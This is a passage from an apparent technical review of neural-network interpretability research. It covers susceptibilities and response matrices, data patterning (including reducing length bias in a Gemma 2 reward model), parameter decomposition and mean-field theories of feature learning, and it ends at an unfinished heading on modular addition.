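The susceptibilities of several observables to several changes in the data form a table called the response matrix. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) show how to read this matrix with an example from the Ising model, a simulated magnet in which spins on a grid point up or down and neighbouring spins tend to point the same way. They divided a 20 × 20 grid into regions A, B and C, with a wall between B and C and A open to both. They measured how individual spins covary with the total spin of each region.

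| Position of the spin | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near B | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| A, near C | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Someone who had never seen the grid could infer from these numbers that it has three regions, that B and C are cut off from each other, and that the two spins in A are at different ends of that region.

How clearly a wall shows up depends on the temperature. In another simulation, Elliott and Murfet split the grid with a wall that had a gap one site wide. At an inverse temperature of about 0.35, a spin's covariance with its own side was more than 25 times its covariance with the far side. Near 0.44, where the magnet has its phase transition, correlations extended through the gap and the ratio fell towards 1. For a neural network, the sampler's nβ may likewise determine which structure is visible.

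In a language model, each row of the matrix represents one token in its context, and each column represents a component such as an attention head. A component's observable is the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary, which is also the basis of the weight-refined LLC. Each entry therefore measures roughly how the component's λ̂ would change if the training data contained more of that token in that context.

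Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average and interpret the sign of what remains. A negative value, which they call expression, means that disturbances to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make a given token less likely, as one would expect if the component helps to predict it. A positive value, which they call suppression, means that such disturbances tend to make the token more likely. They found no simple relation between suppression in this sense and the suppression neurons that other researchers had found by examining direct effects on the output.

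### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model whose attention heads had already been classified by ablation. They estimated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each dataset and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows of a table vary most.

The first direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It was nearly the same for every head. Its values were positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues interpret it as what the model has learned about where words begin and end.

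The second direction accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs examined. The third direction was related to closing brackets, and ablation had already linked three of its five positive heads to that task.

The calculation didn't use any labels for the heads, so its agreement with the known induction circuit is evidence that the matrix reflects the model's organisation. Baker and colleagues also report that susceptibilities hardly correlate with the loss increase from ablating the same heads, which they interpret as a sign that the two methods provide different information. Noise would also produce a low correlation, so the match with the known circuit is stronger evidence. Without that check, a researcher looking for an unknown circuit would have to decide whether a direction with 0.4 per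 cent of the variance meant anything.

The first direction may have a simpler cause than word segmentation. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) defines a component's susceptibility using two posteriors, one in which only the component varies and one in which the whole network does. The second posterior adds a term that depends on how much each token's loss rises when the whole network is disturbed, and this term is the same for every head apart from its scale. Disturbing a network should raise the loss most on tokens it normally predicts well, such as word endings and closing brackets, which are the tokens with positive values. If this explains the positive values, they don't show that every head suppresses word endings.

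### 510 clusters, half of them matched

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M in *Towards Spectroscopy*, using 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text. Each token has a susceptibility vector with one entry per attention head. They removed the part common to all heads, then linked each token to those with the most similar vectors. They then searched for groups of tokens with many links inside the group and few leading out, and found 510 such groups.

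Some clusters separate different uses of one symbol. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall into a different cluster from asterisks that mark italics. Other clusters contain different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens in most of them.

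They explain the clusters through the modes that Chen and Murfet used to describe patterns in text. For example, a full stop may precede a capitalised word or a new line, and one mode captures this contrast. The susceptibility of a token is a weighted sum of the model's responses to all the modes, with weights that depend only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar vectors. Two tokens can also have similar vectors because the model has not learned the mode that distinguishes them.

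Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 met this criterion.

The other 251 clusters could be unmatched for several reasons. The features come from a different model, which may divide up the text differently. Several autoencoder features are usually active on one token, whereas the clustering puts each token in a single group, so a cluster may correspond to a combination of features. Gordon and colleagues give this as a reason to interpret the match rate cautiously. Some unmatched clusters could also be patterns that autoencoders miss, or accidents of the clustering. Training an autoencoder on Pythia-14M would remove the difference between models,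 and ablating the heads that respond most strongly to an unmatched cluster would test whether the model treats its tokens as a group.

The 50.8 per cent of clusters that match an autoencoder feature also need a baseline. Many clusters consist of a single token in one kind of context, such as the exponent 2 after a power sign. Grouping tokens by their identity and the token before them would produce some of the same clusters without examining the network. The share of these simple groups that match an autoencoder feature would provide the baseline.

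The clusters persist in larger models. Gordon and colleagues computed new susceptibilities for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the original clusters still had far fewer outside links than random groups. All these models learned from the same text, so the persistence could reflect patterns in the text more than a shared internal mechanism. When they clustered the larger models' susceptibilities from scratch, Gordon and colleagues found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow, and that larger models respond to more modes at once.

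### Physical systems and a maze

With physical data, experimenters can change the distribution by adjusting a known parameter. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports a test on percolation, which concerns whether occupied sites on a grid form a connected path from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate 16 × 16 grids that always contained such a path. A parameter h between 0.35 and 0.6 set how densely the sites were filled.

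The ordinary susceptibility mainly showed that the model was fitting the middle of this range first. A second version was restricted to critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible given the sites generated so far. It was larger for sparse grids, which suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from them. Retraining confirmed this prediction. Models trained mostly on sparse grids learned to generate tall connected clusters sooner, and models trained mostly on dense grids learned to do so later.

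The researchers also tried the loss, the size of its gradient, and the dot product between the gradient on grids of a given density and the gradient at critical sites. None gave the prediction as clearly, although the dot product showed some of the same structure. A calculation on paper also comes close to giving the prediction. A model that ignores paths gives each site a probability of about h of being occupied, so its loss at a critical site is −log h, which is 1.05 at h = 0.35 but only 0.51 at h = 0.6. Ignoring paths therefore adds about twice as much loss at each critical site on the sparse grids.

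In a second experiment, a transformer predicted the motion of colliding particles. The attention heads' susceptibility to the total collision force changed from positive to negative just as the error on colliding particles fell sharply. The whole network's susceptibility showed no clear change of sign. The error alone would have revealed the new ability, but the heads' susceptibility also showed that they contributed to it.

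In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found changes in a network that its behaviour alone would not have revealed. Their agent is a mouse that learns to reach cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, and the change to the data is in how often the mouse starts from a given position. The susceptibilities and several measures of complexity continued to decline late in training, when the mouse's policy was nearly fixed. To check the susceptibilities with a different method, the researchers added vectors to the network's internal activity to push the mouse off course. The mouse was, on average, harder to steer away from the directions of movement they had identified using the susceptibilities.

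### Do susceptibilities need singularities?

The derivation of the susceptibility needs only averages over a posterior, so it applies equally to a regular model. We can see what it measures there by taking the landscape to be a bowl with Hessian H. The draws then follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ = (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Let φ and ΔL have gradients a and b at the trained setting, and constant second-derivative matrices A and B. Then

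Cov(φ, ΔL) = aᵀΣb + ½·tr(AΣBΣ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If the observable is the training loss, a is close to zero at a trained setting and only the second term remains. That term is large when the loss and ΔL curve strongly along the same directions. Two heads in a regular model could therefore have quite different response profiles, and a circuit could show up in the matrix through ordinary curvature. Elliott and Murfet's primer also uses this bowl, known as the Laplace approximation, to explain what susceptibilities mean geometrically.

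The first term connects them to influence functions, an older tool for estimating how giving more weight to one training example would change the loss on a test example. The classical formula multiplies the two examples' gradients with the inverse of the Hessian between them. That inverse doesn't exist when the Hessian has flat directions, so practitioners usually add a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The Bayesian influence function replaces this calculation with a covariance over posterior draws. Baker and colleagues show that it is the susceptibility for which φ is the loss on the test example. When the loss is bowl-shaped, its leading term is the classical formula with damping γ/nβ, apart from an overall factor. With a very strong tether, this term reduces to the dot product of the two gradients divided by γ.

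The Bayesian version could still be more accurate where the bowl approximation fails, and it avoids inverting a huge matrix. Singular learning theory contributes a proof, in Elliott and Murfet's *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026), that estimates of susceptibilities from finite data approach the right values as the dataset grows, even when the model is singular. The proof doesn't show that a singularity determines those values, and it doesn't remove the sampler's own errors.

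### Patterning

If the response matrix predicts how a network's structure responds to data, researchers can also use it in reverse to look for data that would produce a chosen structure. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call this the dual of interpretability.

Suppose adding a unit of one kind of data raises observable P by 2 and Q by 1, and adding a unit of a second kind raises both by 1. Adding a unit of the first kind and removing a unit of the second then raises P by 1 and leaves Q unchanged. With thousands of training examples and only a few observables, many changes to the data can achieve the same target. Wang and Murfet use the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of responses, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes. The calculation divides by the strength of each response, so when a target depends on weak responses, it requires large changes to the data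 and errors in the estimates are amplified.

They first targeted the small language model's induction circuit, using the second principal direction to find the tokens most closely associated with it. They multiplied these tokens' contribution to the training loss by a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier than usual. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while those with the normal weight of 1 had one or sometimes two.

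This shows that the direction has a causal link to the circuit. But induction heads predict repeated sequences, and a researcher who knows that could change the weight of every repeated pair of tokens instead. Comparing the two methods would show how much the susceptibilities add.

In the second experiment, a transformer has to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model can therefore fit all the training data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

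Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for training strings that affected λ̂ differently under the two rules. Two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings also have two extra brackets of one kind, but closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones partway through the string. Both rules reject both types. Wang and Murfet then made versions of the data with more strings of one type or the other and trained 100 new models on each version.

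| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

The first change eliminated the nesting rule, as predicted, and the second made it more common. λ̂ changed as intended only in the first case, rising for models that check nesting and hardly moving for the others. In the second case, λ̂ fell for all models, and most for those that check nesting, although the "almost equal" strings were meant to raise it for models that compare counts. The difference in λ̂ between the rules still moved in the intended direction, so the prediction about training was right even though the predicted mechanism was wrong. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a linear formula.

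The exact λ could not have changed if the new data only made some existing strings more common. If a solution fits every training string perfectly and no string's frequency changes by more than a factor of two, the loss near that solution also changes by at most a factor of two. This can alter the constant in the volume law but not the exponent, λ. The free energy therefore shifts by a bounded amount that doesn't grow with log n. Patterning here controls effective degeneracy at a particular scale.

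### Removing a bias from reward models

The largest application so far concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that are longer or more elaborately formatted. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The training data were 74,508 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

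They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test with three levels. At the Easy level the better answer is also longer or more formatted, at the Normal level the styles match, and at the Hard level the worse answer has the more elaborate style. They aimed for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. They used the response matrix to convert this target into a weight for every training pair, then trained a new model with those weights. They also used a finer target, with separate goals for five subject areas at each level, which made fifteen observables. RewardBench 2 is a separate test with its own questions. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

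| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17 with three observables, so the model relied much less on style. It didn't become a better judge of content, since the gain on Hard nearly equals the loss on Easy, and accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly. The finer target raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than four points. Neither test is a fully independent check, because the researchers used RM-Bench to define the target and consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

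The closest competing method, SteerRM, needs no training. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to formatting and suppresses them while the model runs. Its best reported gain on Hard is 10.3 points, or 13.2 with features selected using examples from RM-Bench, compared with 14.2 for patterning. These gains come from different base models, so the one-point difference means little. Collecting better data works much better than either method. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on a curated set of 26 million pairs scores 86.5 on Hard.

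Weighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse than patterning. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the same scale, the model overshot and became more accurate on Hard than on Easy. It also lost far more accuracy on RewardBench 2 than it did with patterning. The correlation between length and the patterning weights was only −0.23, so the weights contain information beyond length.

Because each pair had its own weight, Wang and colleagues could also trace a failure. With three observables, accuracy fell by 44 points on Easy questions that sound dangerous but should be answered, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. They suspected the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the better answer was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall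 to 13 points without weakening the result on Hard.

The weights also worked on other models in the family. They raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture and training history, improved by only 2.8 points, while SteerRM achieved a gain of 9.2 points on a reward model built on the same base. The useful information in the weights seems to come partly from the data and partly from how one family of models learns from it.

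The intervention was far too large for the linear formula to be reliable. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.56 around an average near 1, and 5 per cent were negative. For pairs with negative weights, the researchers swapped the better and worse answers, which is only a rough equivalent. They treat the formula as giving a direction for the change, and say its success at this size is an experimental finding that the theory doesn't predict.

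Estimating the matrix took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The sampler ran with nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, so in the bowl approximation a curvature must exceed about 167 to matter more than the tether. If most curvatures are well below that, the leading term for each training pair is close to a dot product between two gradients, which can be computed without sampling. Retraining with weights from those dot products would show whether sampling gives better results.

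## Can removing degeneracy make a network easier to read?

For positive inputs, the pair of ReLU neurons with output (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x has four weights, but its behaviour depends only on the slope a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. The individual weights are therefore largely arbitrary, and interpreting them one by one would be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that degeneracy obscures trained networks in the same way on a much larger scale. They propose rewriting a network in a form that stays the same when its weights change without affecting its behaviour. They expect fewer parts to interact in this form, which should make circuits easier to see.

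Bushnaq and colleagues measure success by an effective parameter count, which is twice the learning coefficient at a chosen loss tolerance ε instead of in the limit as ε goes to zero. As in the Pythia-1B measurements, the loss is how far the outputs differ from the trained network's, so a different function with the same accuracy doesn't count as equivalent. For the two neurons, the count is 1. They conjecture that a description with no degeneracy would need exactly this many numbers. They leave open how to choose ε, but suggest that it could be based on the variation between training runs.

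### From free directions to missing connections

For ReLU networks, they give a proof that two kinds of exact degeneracy, linear dependence between activations and synchronised neurons, can be converted into missing connections. The proof doesn't cover linear dependence between gradients. In the earlier example of dependent activations, a third neuron's output equals the sum of the first two. Adding the third neuron's outgoing weights to those of the other two and setting its own to zero leaves the next layer's inputs unchanged. If that layer has 100 neurons, the 100 free directions become 100 missing connections.

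Synchronised neurons, which fire on the same inputs, need a change of coordinates. For example, when the neurons ReLU(2a + b) and ReLU(a + b) are both on, the first minus the second is a, and twice the second minus the first is b. Each new coordinate depends on only one input, so two of the four connections disappear.

The proof has a gap here because it applies ReLU directly to the new coordinates. With a = 3 and b = −1, both neurons are on, but ReLU would change the second coordinate from −1 to 0. The simplification works if one keeps the original on–off switch as a separate part, but that switch still depends on both inputs.

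### The interaction basis

Exact dependences are rare in real networks, so the same group designed a more practical method, the interaction basis. It describes each layer's activity using a new set of directions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that starts at the last layer and works backwards, comparing each layer with the layer after it.

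1. Record the layer's activity on many inputs and find its principal components. Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to equal variance.
2. Measure how strongly the next layer responds to a small change in each remaining direction. Drop the directions that have almost no effect.
3. Rotate the remaining directions so that each affects as few directions in the next layer as possible, and rescale them by the size of their effect.
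4. Estimate how much each direction contributes to each direction in the next layer, and draw the contributions as a graph.

In the layer where the third neuron is the sum of the first two, the first step leaves two directions. If the next layer uses only the difference between the first two neurons, the second step leaves one.

The rotation works perfectly in a purely linear network. Two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 connections between them, but in the new basis at most 100 remain, one for each direction. This isn't guaranteed in nonlinear networks. The derivation of the basis also assumes that a layer's activity is independent of the gradients that reach it, and that the curvature of the loss hardly couples different layers.

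### Are modular networks more degenerate?

If the graph splits into modules with few interactions between them, researchers can study each module separately. Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect such modules. Suppose one module has a free parameter u and another has a free parameter v. If the modules don't interact, both parameters can change at once and neither adds to λ. If they do interact, changing both may raise the loss by u²v², which adds 1/2 to λ. All else equal, a network with fewer interactions between modules should therefore have a lower λ, and according to singular learning theory, the posterior favours a lower λ.

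A further approximation extends this to interactions of different strengths. A connection weaker than √ε has no detectable effect, and above that threshold its effect grows with the logarithm of its strength. At ε = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.01, and one connection of strength 1 has the same effect as two of strength 0.1. An algorithm can then look for modules by dividing the graph where the connections between the parts have the smallest total effect.

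The argument counts only the freedom inside the modules and holds the connections between them fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this, and linear networks show how much it can matter. Suppose the product of two 100 × 100 weight matrices must equal a full-rank target made of two separate 50 × 50 blocks. If the connections between the blocks stay at zero, λ is 2,500. If they can vary, λ is 5,000, the same as for a full-rank target in which every input affects every output. The modular target loses its advantage because the data constrain an input's effect on an output just as tightly when that effect is zero.

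Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix, and the second by its inverse, also scrambles the hidden layer without changing λ. So λ doesn't favour a modular arrangement in this network, even when the task is modular. Nonlinear networks allow less scrambling and might behave differently. One could test this by training them on the same task with and without a penalty on connections between modules, and comparing λ̂ at equal loss.

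### The trial

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the local interaction basis against a baseline of ordinary principal components. They removed the weakest connections in each basis until performance fell below a set level, then counted the connections that remained.

| Network | Permitted loss of performance | Connections needed, compared with principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 5 runs | Accuracy stays above 99.9% | Attention: fewer in 5 of 5 runs; MLP: fewer in 3 of 5 |
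| Image classifier, 5 runs | 0.1 percentage points of accuracy | Fewer in every layer and run |
| TinyStories-1M | 0.1 in loss | Fewer in attention and MLP layers |
| GPT-2 small | 0.1 in loss | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results |

The modular-addition networks added numbers modulo 113. Their known algorithm uses waves of a few frequencies, so an interpretable direction should mostly carry one frequency. Among the ten most important directions in each of three layers across five runs, 74 of 150 met this standard in the new basis and 68 in the baseline. One run accounted for the whole advantage. The new basis was better at leaving out directions that don't affect the output. In the middle layer, it kept 3 such directions across the five runs, while the baseline kept about 14. After some tuning, the search for modules mostly separated the frequencies in the best run, but it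 didn't do so reliably.

The clearest success was the image classifier, a small network with 60 neurons in each of two hidden layers. About 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve its accuracy. In each layer, the new basis isolated one direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread that distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, overall accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, as one would expect if later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

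The language models were much harder to read. In GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections using either basis. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components showed this too. Most of the other directions they examined had no clear meaning, and they saw no sign of modules in the graph.

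### Why language models resisted

Too little data may explain part of the difference between the two language models. The researchers measured the responses between layers on 500 texts for GPT-2 small and on 50,000 for TinyStories-1M, a far smaller model. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because they judged that even removing 90 per cent of the connections, rather than 80, would not make the graph readable.

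They suspect the more basic problem is that the method allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions. If two neurons represent three features at 120 degrees to one another, the activity varies in both dimensions and the next layer responds to both. The method therefore drops neither dimension, and no rotation of the two axes can give each of the three features its own axis.

Averaging over the whole dataset could add to the difficulty, because a direction that matters only for computer code still counts as used, even though it has no effect on most text. A model with many abilities may use only a small fraction of its directions on any one input and still have almost none that are unused on every input.

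### Taking the parameters apart

Several of the same researchers then looked for the parts of a network that go unused on each individual input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training makes the components as simple as possible and requires a small number of them to reproduce the network's output on any given input. For instance, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if that fact is spread over several layers. Deleting the component should not change the output on text that doesn't involve the fact.

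This keeps the central idea of the degeneracy argument, because a component leaves out the same two kinds of directions that the interaction basis drops: those with no activity and those with no effect on the output. However, the method measures a component's simplicity by the rank of its matrices, not by λ, and that rank depends on how the architecture divides the computation into layers. Braun and colleagues speculate that some form of the weight-refined LLC could provide a measure without this dependence. A related method stays closer to the loss landscape. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), local loss landscape decomposition looks for directions in parameter space that reconstruct the gradients on individual inputs, instead of components that add up to the weights.

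There can be more components than neurons, so superposition is no longer an obstacle in principle. In a toy model that stores five features in two neurons, Braun and colleagues recovered one component per feature, though the components were about 11 per cent too small. But each component took as much memory as the entire network, and they had to guess in advance how many would be active.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removes both requirements. Its components are rank-one matrices, and a second network predicts how important each one is on a given input. During training, the method shrinks the unimportant components by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. Each input therefore has its own flat region of parameter space, with one dimension for every unimportant component. The method also handles redundancy. In the earlier example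 f(a,b) = a + b − ab, deleting either a or b alone is harmless, but deleting both changes the output, so the method must treat at least one of them as important.

The new method reduced the error in component size to about 1 per cent in the five-feature model. It also contradicted an earlier result for a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The earlier method had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, but the new one showed that the matrix acts as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier result to a bad guess about the number of active components. They had been unsure which answer to expect, so this toy model was not a fully independent check on either method.

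### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. They decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and internal activity. They found 9,972 components in use, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position in a text. The model's use of GELU is not an obstacle, because the method does not require exact symmetry or singularity. It tests each supposed freedom by changing the weights and comparing outputs.

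The table shows how well the components reproduce the model. The last column gives the fraction of the original training compute at which the model itself had the same loss.

| Components used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant components removed | 2.94 | 12% |

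Random shrinking rarely finds the most damaging combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues also trained against an adversary that searches for it. After 20 search steps, the adversary could make the predictions diverge from the original by 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40. So shrinking some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still destroys the model's behaviour. They don't expect complete robustness, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would otherwise almost never coincide. But they don't know how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

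The number of components in use appears to depend more on the network than on how many are available. When the researchers varied the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. An AI judge found the inputs that activate a component about as coherent as those for standard transcoders. For a given number of active parts, the decomposition reproduced the model better than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

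Analyzing a network one attention head at a time can miss a mechanism that spans several heads. In one case, a pair of components makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, and ablating one of the pair greatly reduced that attention. Estimating λ̂ for each head would split this mechanism across several measurements.

Scaling further is difficult. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that on larger models the adversarial decomposition is uninterpretable and works poorly for editing. It takes less computation to decompose only the part of a network that handles chosen inputs and leave the rest as one large remainder. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) used this approach to extract the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages.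 This took about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other text.

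## What do mean-field theory and renormalisation say about features?

Parameter decomposition searches one trained network for parts. Physicists more often take a whole class of networks and calculate what a typical neuron will do as the networks become very large. Such a calculation can explain why a feature forms and how much data that takes, which searching trained weights can't. But the result depends on how the networks are scaled up, and in the best-known limit they learn no features.

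### The infinitely wide network

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x),

and draw all its weights at random, giving the output weights a variance of 1/N. The output is a sum of N independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it follows a normal distribution when N is large. The covariance between the outputs on two inputs x and x′ is called the kernel:

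K(x, x′) = average of σ(w·x)·σ(w·x′) over random w.

It measures how similar the two inputs look to a random neuron.

Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, review what happens when one trains such a network by noisy gradient descent until it settles into its posterior. In the limit of infinite width, the average prediction follows from the kernel alone. With a single training example (x₁, y₁) and a noise variance of κ², it is

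f(x) = y₁ · K(x, x₁) / (K(x₁, x₁) + κ²).

The network copies the label to similar inputs, and random neurons still determine which inputs count as similar. Ringel and colleagues call this lazy learning because anything the input weights might encode about the data doesn't affect the output. A researcher examining such a network would find no circuits.

Real networks are rarely in this regime. The corrections to the kernel limit depend on the number of training examples divided by the width, so the limit is accurate only when the width is much larger than the number of examples. Typical widths are about a thousand neurons, or a hundred channels in an image network. The kernel versions also perform worse, by around 5 per cent in careful comparisons.

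Convolutional networks apply the same small filters to every patch of an image. In the infinite-width limit, if the activation function is linear, their kernel is identical to that of a network with no filters, so the filters make no difference to what the network learns.

### Making the neurons cooperate

Mean-field theories describe each neuron as responding to the average effect of all the others. They use much smaller output weights so that the network still learns features in the infinite-width limit. If 10,000 neurons each contribute about 0.01 to the output with random signs, the total is about 1, so small adjustments are enough to fit the data. If each contributes only 0.0001, random signs give a total of about 0.01, and the output reaches 1 only when nearly all the contributions have the same sign. The neurons can achieve this most easily by aligning their input weights with whatever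 the target depends on.

Ringel and colleagues compare two approximations for networks of finite width. In kernel scaling, training multiplies the whole kernel by one number. This approximation predicts the outputs of many networks accurately, but it can't describe how training makes a network more sensitive to one direction in the input than to another. In kernel adaptation, training can change the kernel by different amounts in different directions, which is closer to what interpretability researchers mean by learning a feature.

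The review's worked example is a linear convolutional network whose target depends on one hidden pattern in each patch. According to kernel adaptation, the variance of the filter weights grows along that pattern and stays the same in every other direction. With 100 pixels per patch, full mean-field scaling raises the variance along the pattern from 0.01 to about 1, which reduces the amount of data the network needs. For 100 such patches, or 10,000 pixels, the network needs about 10,000 examples in the kernel limit, about 1,000 under a milder form of mean-field scaling, and about 100 under the full form, ignoring constant factors. The review's experiments used the milder form, and the amount of data needed grew as the ¾ power of the input size, as predicted.

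Field theorists have also derived power laws for how error falls with more data, and an equation for training that connects two kernel limits, one for early training and one for the final equilibrium. The lowest-order correction in 1/N leads to the rule, mentioned earlier, for transferring learning rates from small networks to large ones, although Ringel and colleagues note that this expansion converges well only when the width far exceeds the number of examples.

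### From an action to a neuron's weights

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses kernel adaptation to calculate, in four steps, how the weights of individual neurons change when a network begins to learn a new feature.

1. Write the posterior as exp(−S). The action S is minus the logarithm of a setting's probability, up to a constant. It combines the squared error with a penalty on large weights.
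2. Sum over the output weights, and replace the influence of the other neurons by its average. This leaves a separate action for each neuron's input weights w:

   S(w) = A|w|² − B·(Σ tᵢσ(w·xᵢ))²,

   where tᵢ is the remaining error on training example i. The first term keeps the weights small. The second rewards a neuron for being active in a pattern that matches the errors, and B is larger when the network is narrower or the noise is lower.
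3. Compute the kernel for neurons distributed as exp(−S(w)), use it to make predictions, and find the errors that remain. They must equal the errors assumed in step 2, so one solves for a self-consistent value.
4. Increase the width, the input dimension and the amount of data together. S(w) becomes a large number times a fixed function, and the neurons gather around its lowest minima.

The first test was a task with 150 random inputs. The target was z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), where z is the input measured along one hidden direction. A kernel learner finds the linear part easily, but it treats more than half a million cubic functions as equally likely, so it needs about half a million examples to find the cubic part. The actual networks, which had 700 neurons, began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples. Learning the linear part first turns neurons towards the hidden direction, where they can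 also express the cubic part.

The theory predicts that this change is abrupt. At high noise, S(w) has one lowest minimum, where a neuron is not aligned with the hidden direction. As the noise falls, two more minima, where the neuron points along or against that direction, become as low as the first, and some neurons move to them. Each neuron that specialises in this way lowers the error that favours specialising, so specialised and unspecialised neurons coexist over a range of noise levels. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in a vapour, where each droplet lowers the pressure that favours forming more.

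Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each setting by Langevin dynamics, which samples from the posterior. For these network sizes, their formula predicts the transition at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part at about that level. The distribution of neurons along the hidden direction was closer to the predicted one in larger networks. The theory is exact only up to the transition, so how much the networks learn beyond it is less certain.

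The calculation averages over all possible inputs instead of summing over training examples, so training and test error are the same. It also doesn't describe how the network changes during training. Rubin and colleagues therefore checked separately that delayed generalisation accompanies the transition. They trained networks on only 600 examples and reduced the width from 2,800 neurons to 700. The narrowest networks developed the new minima most clearly, and their test loss fell sharply after a long delay. Narrower networks generalised better because they are further from the kernel limit.

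### Modular addition

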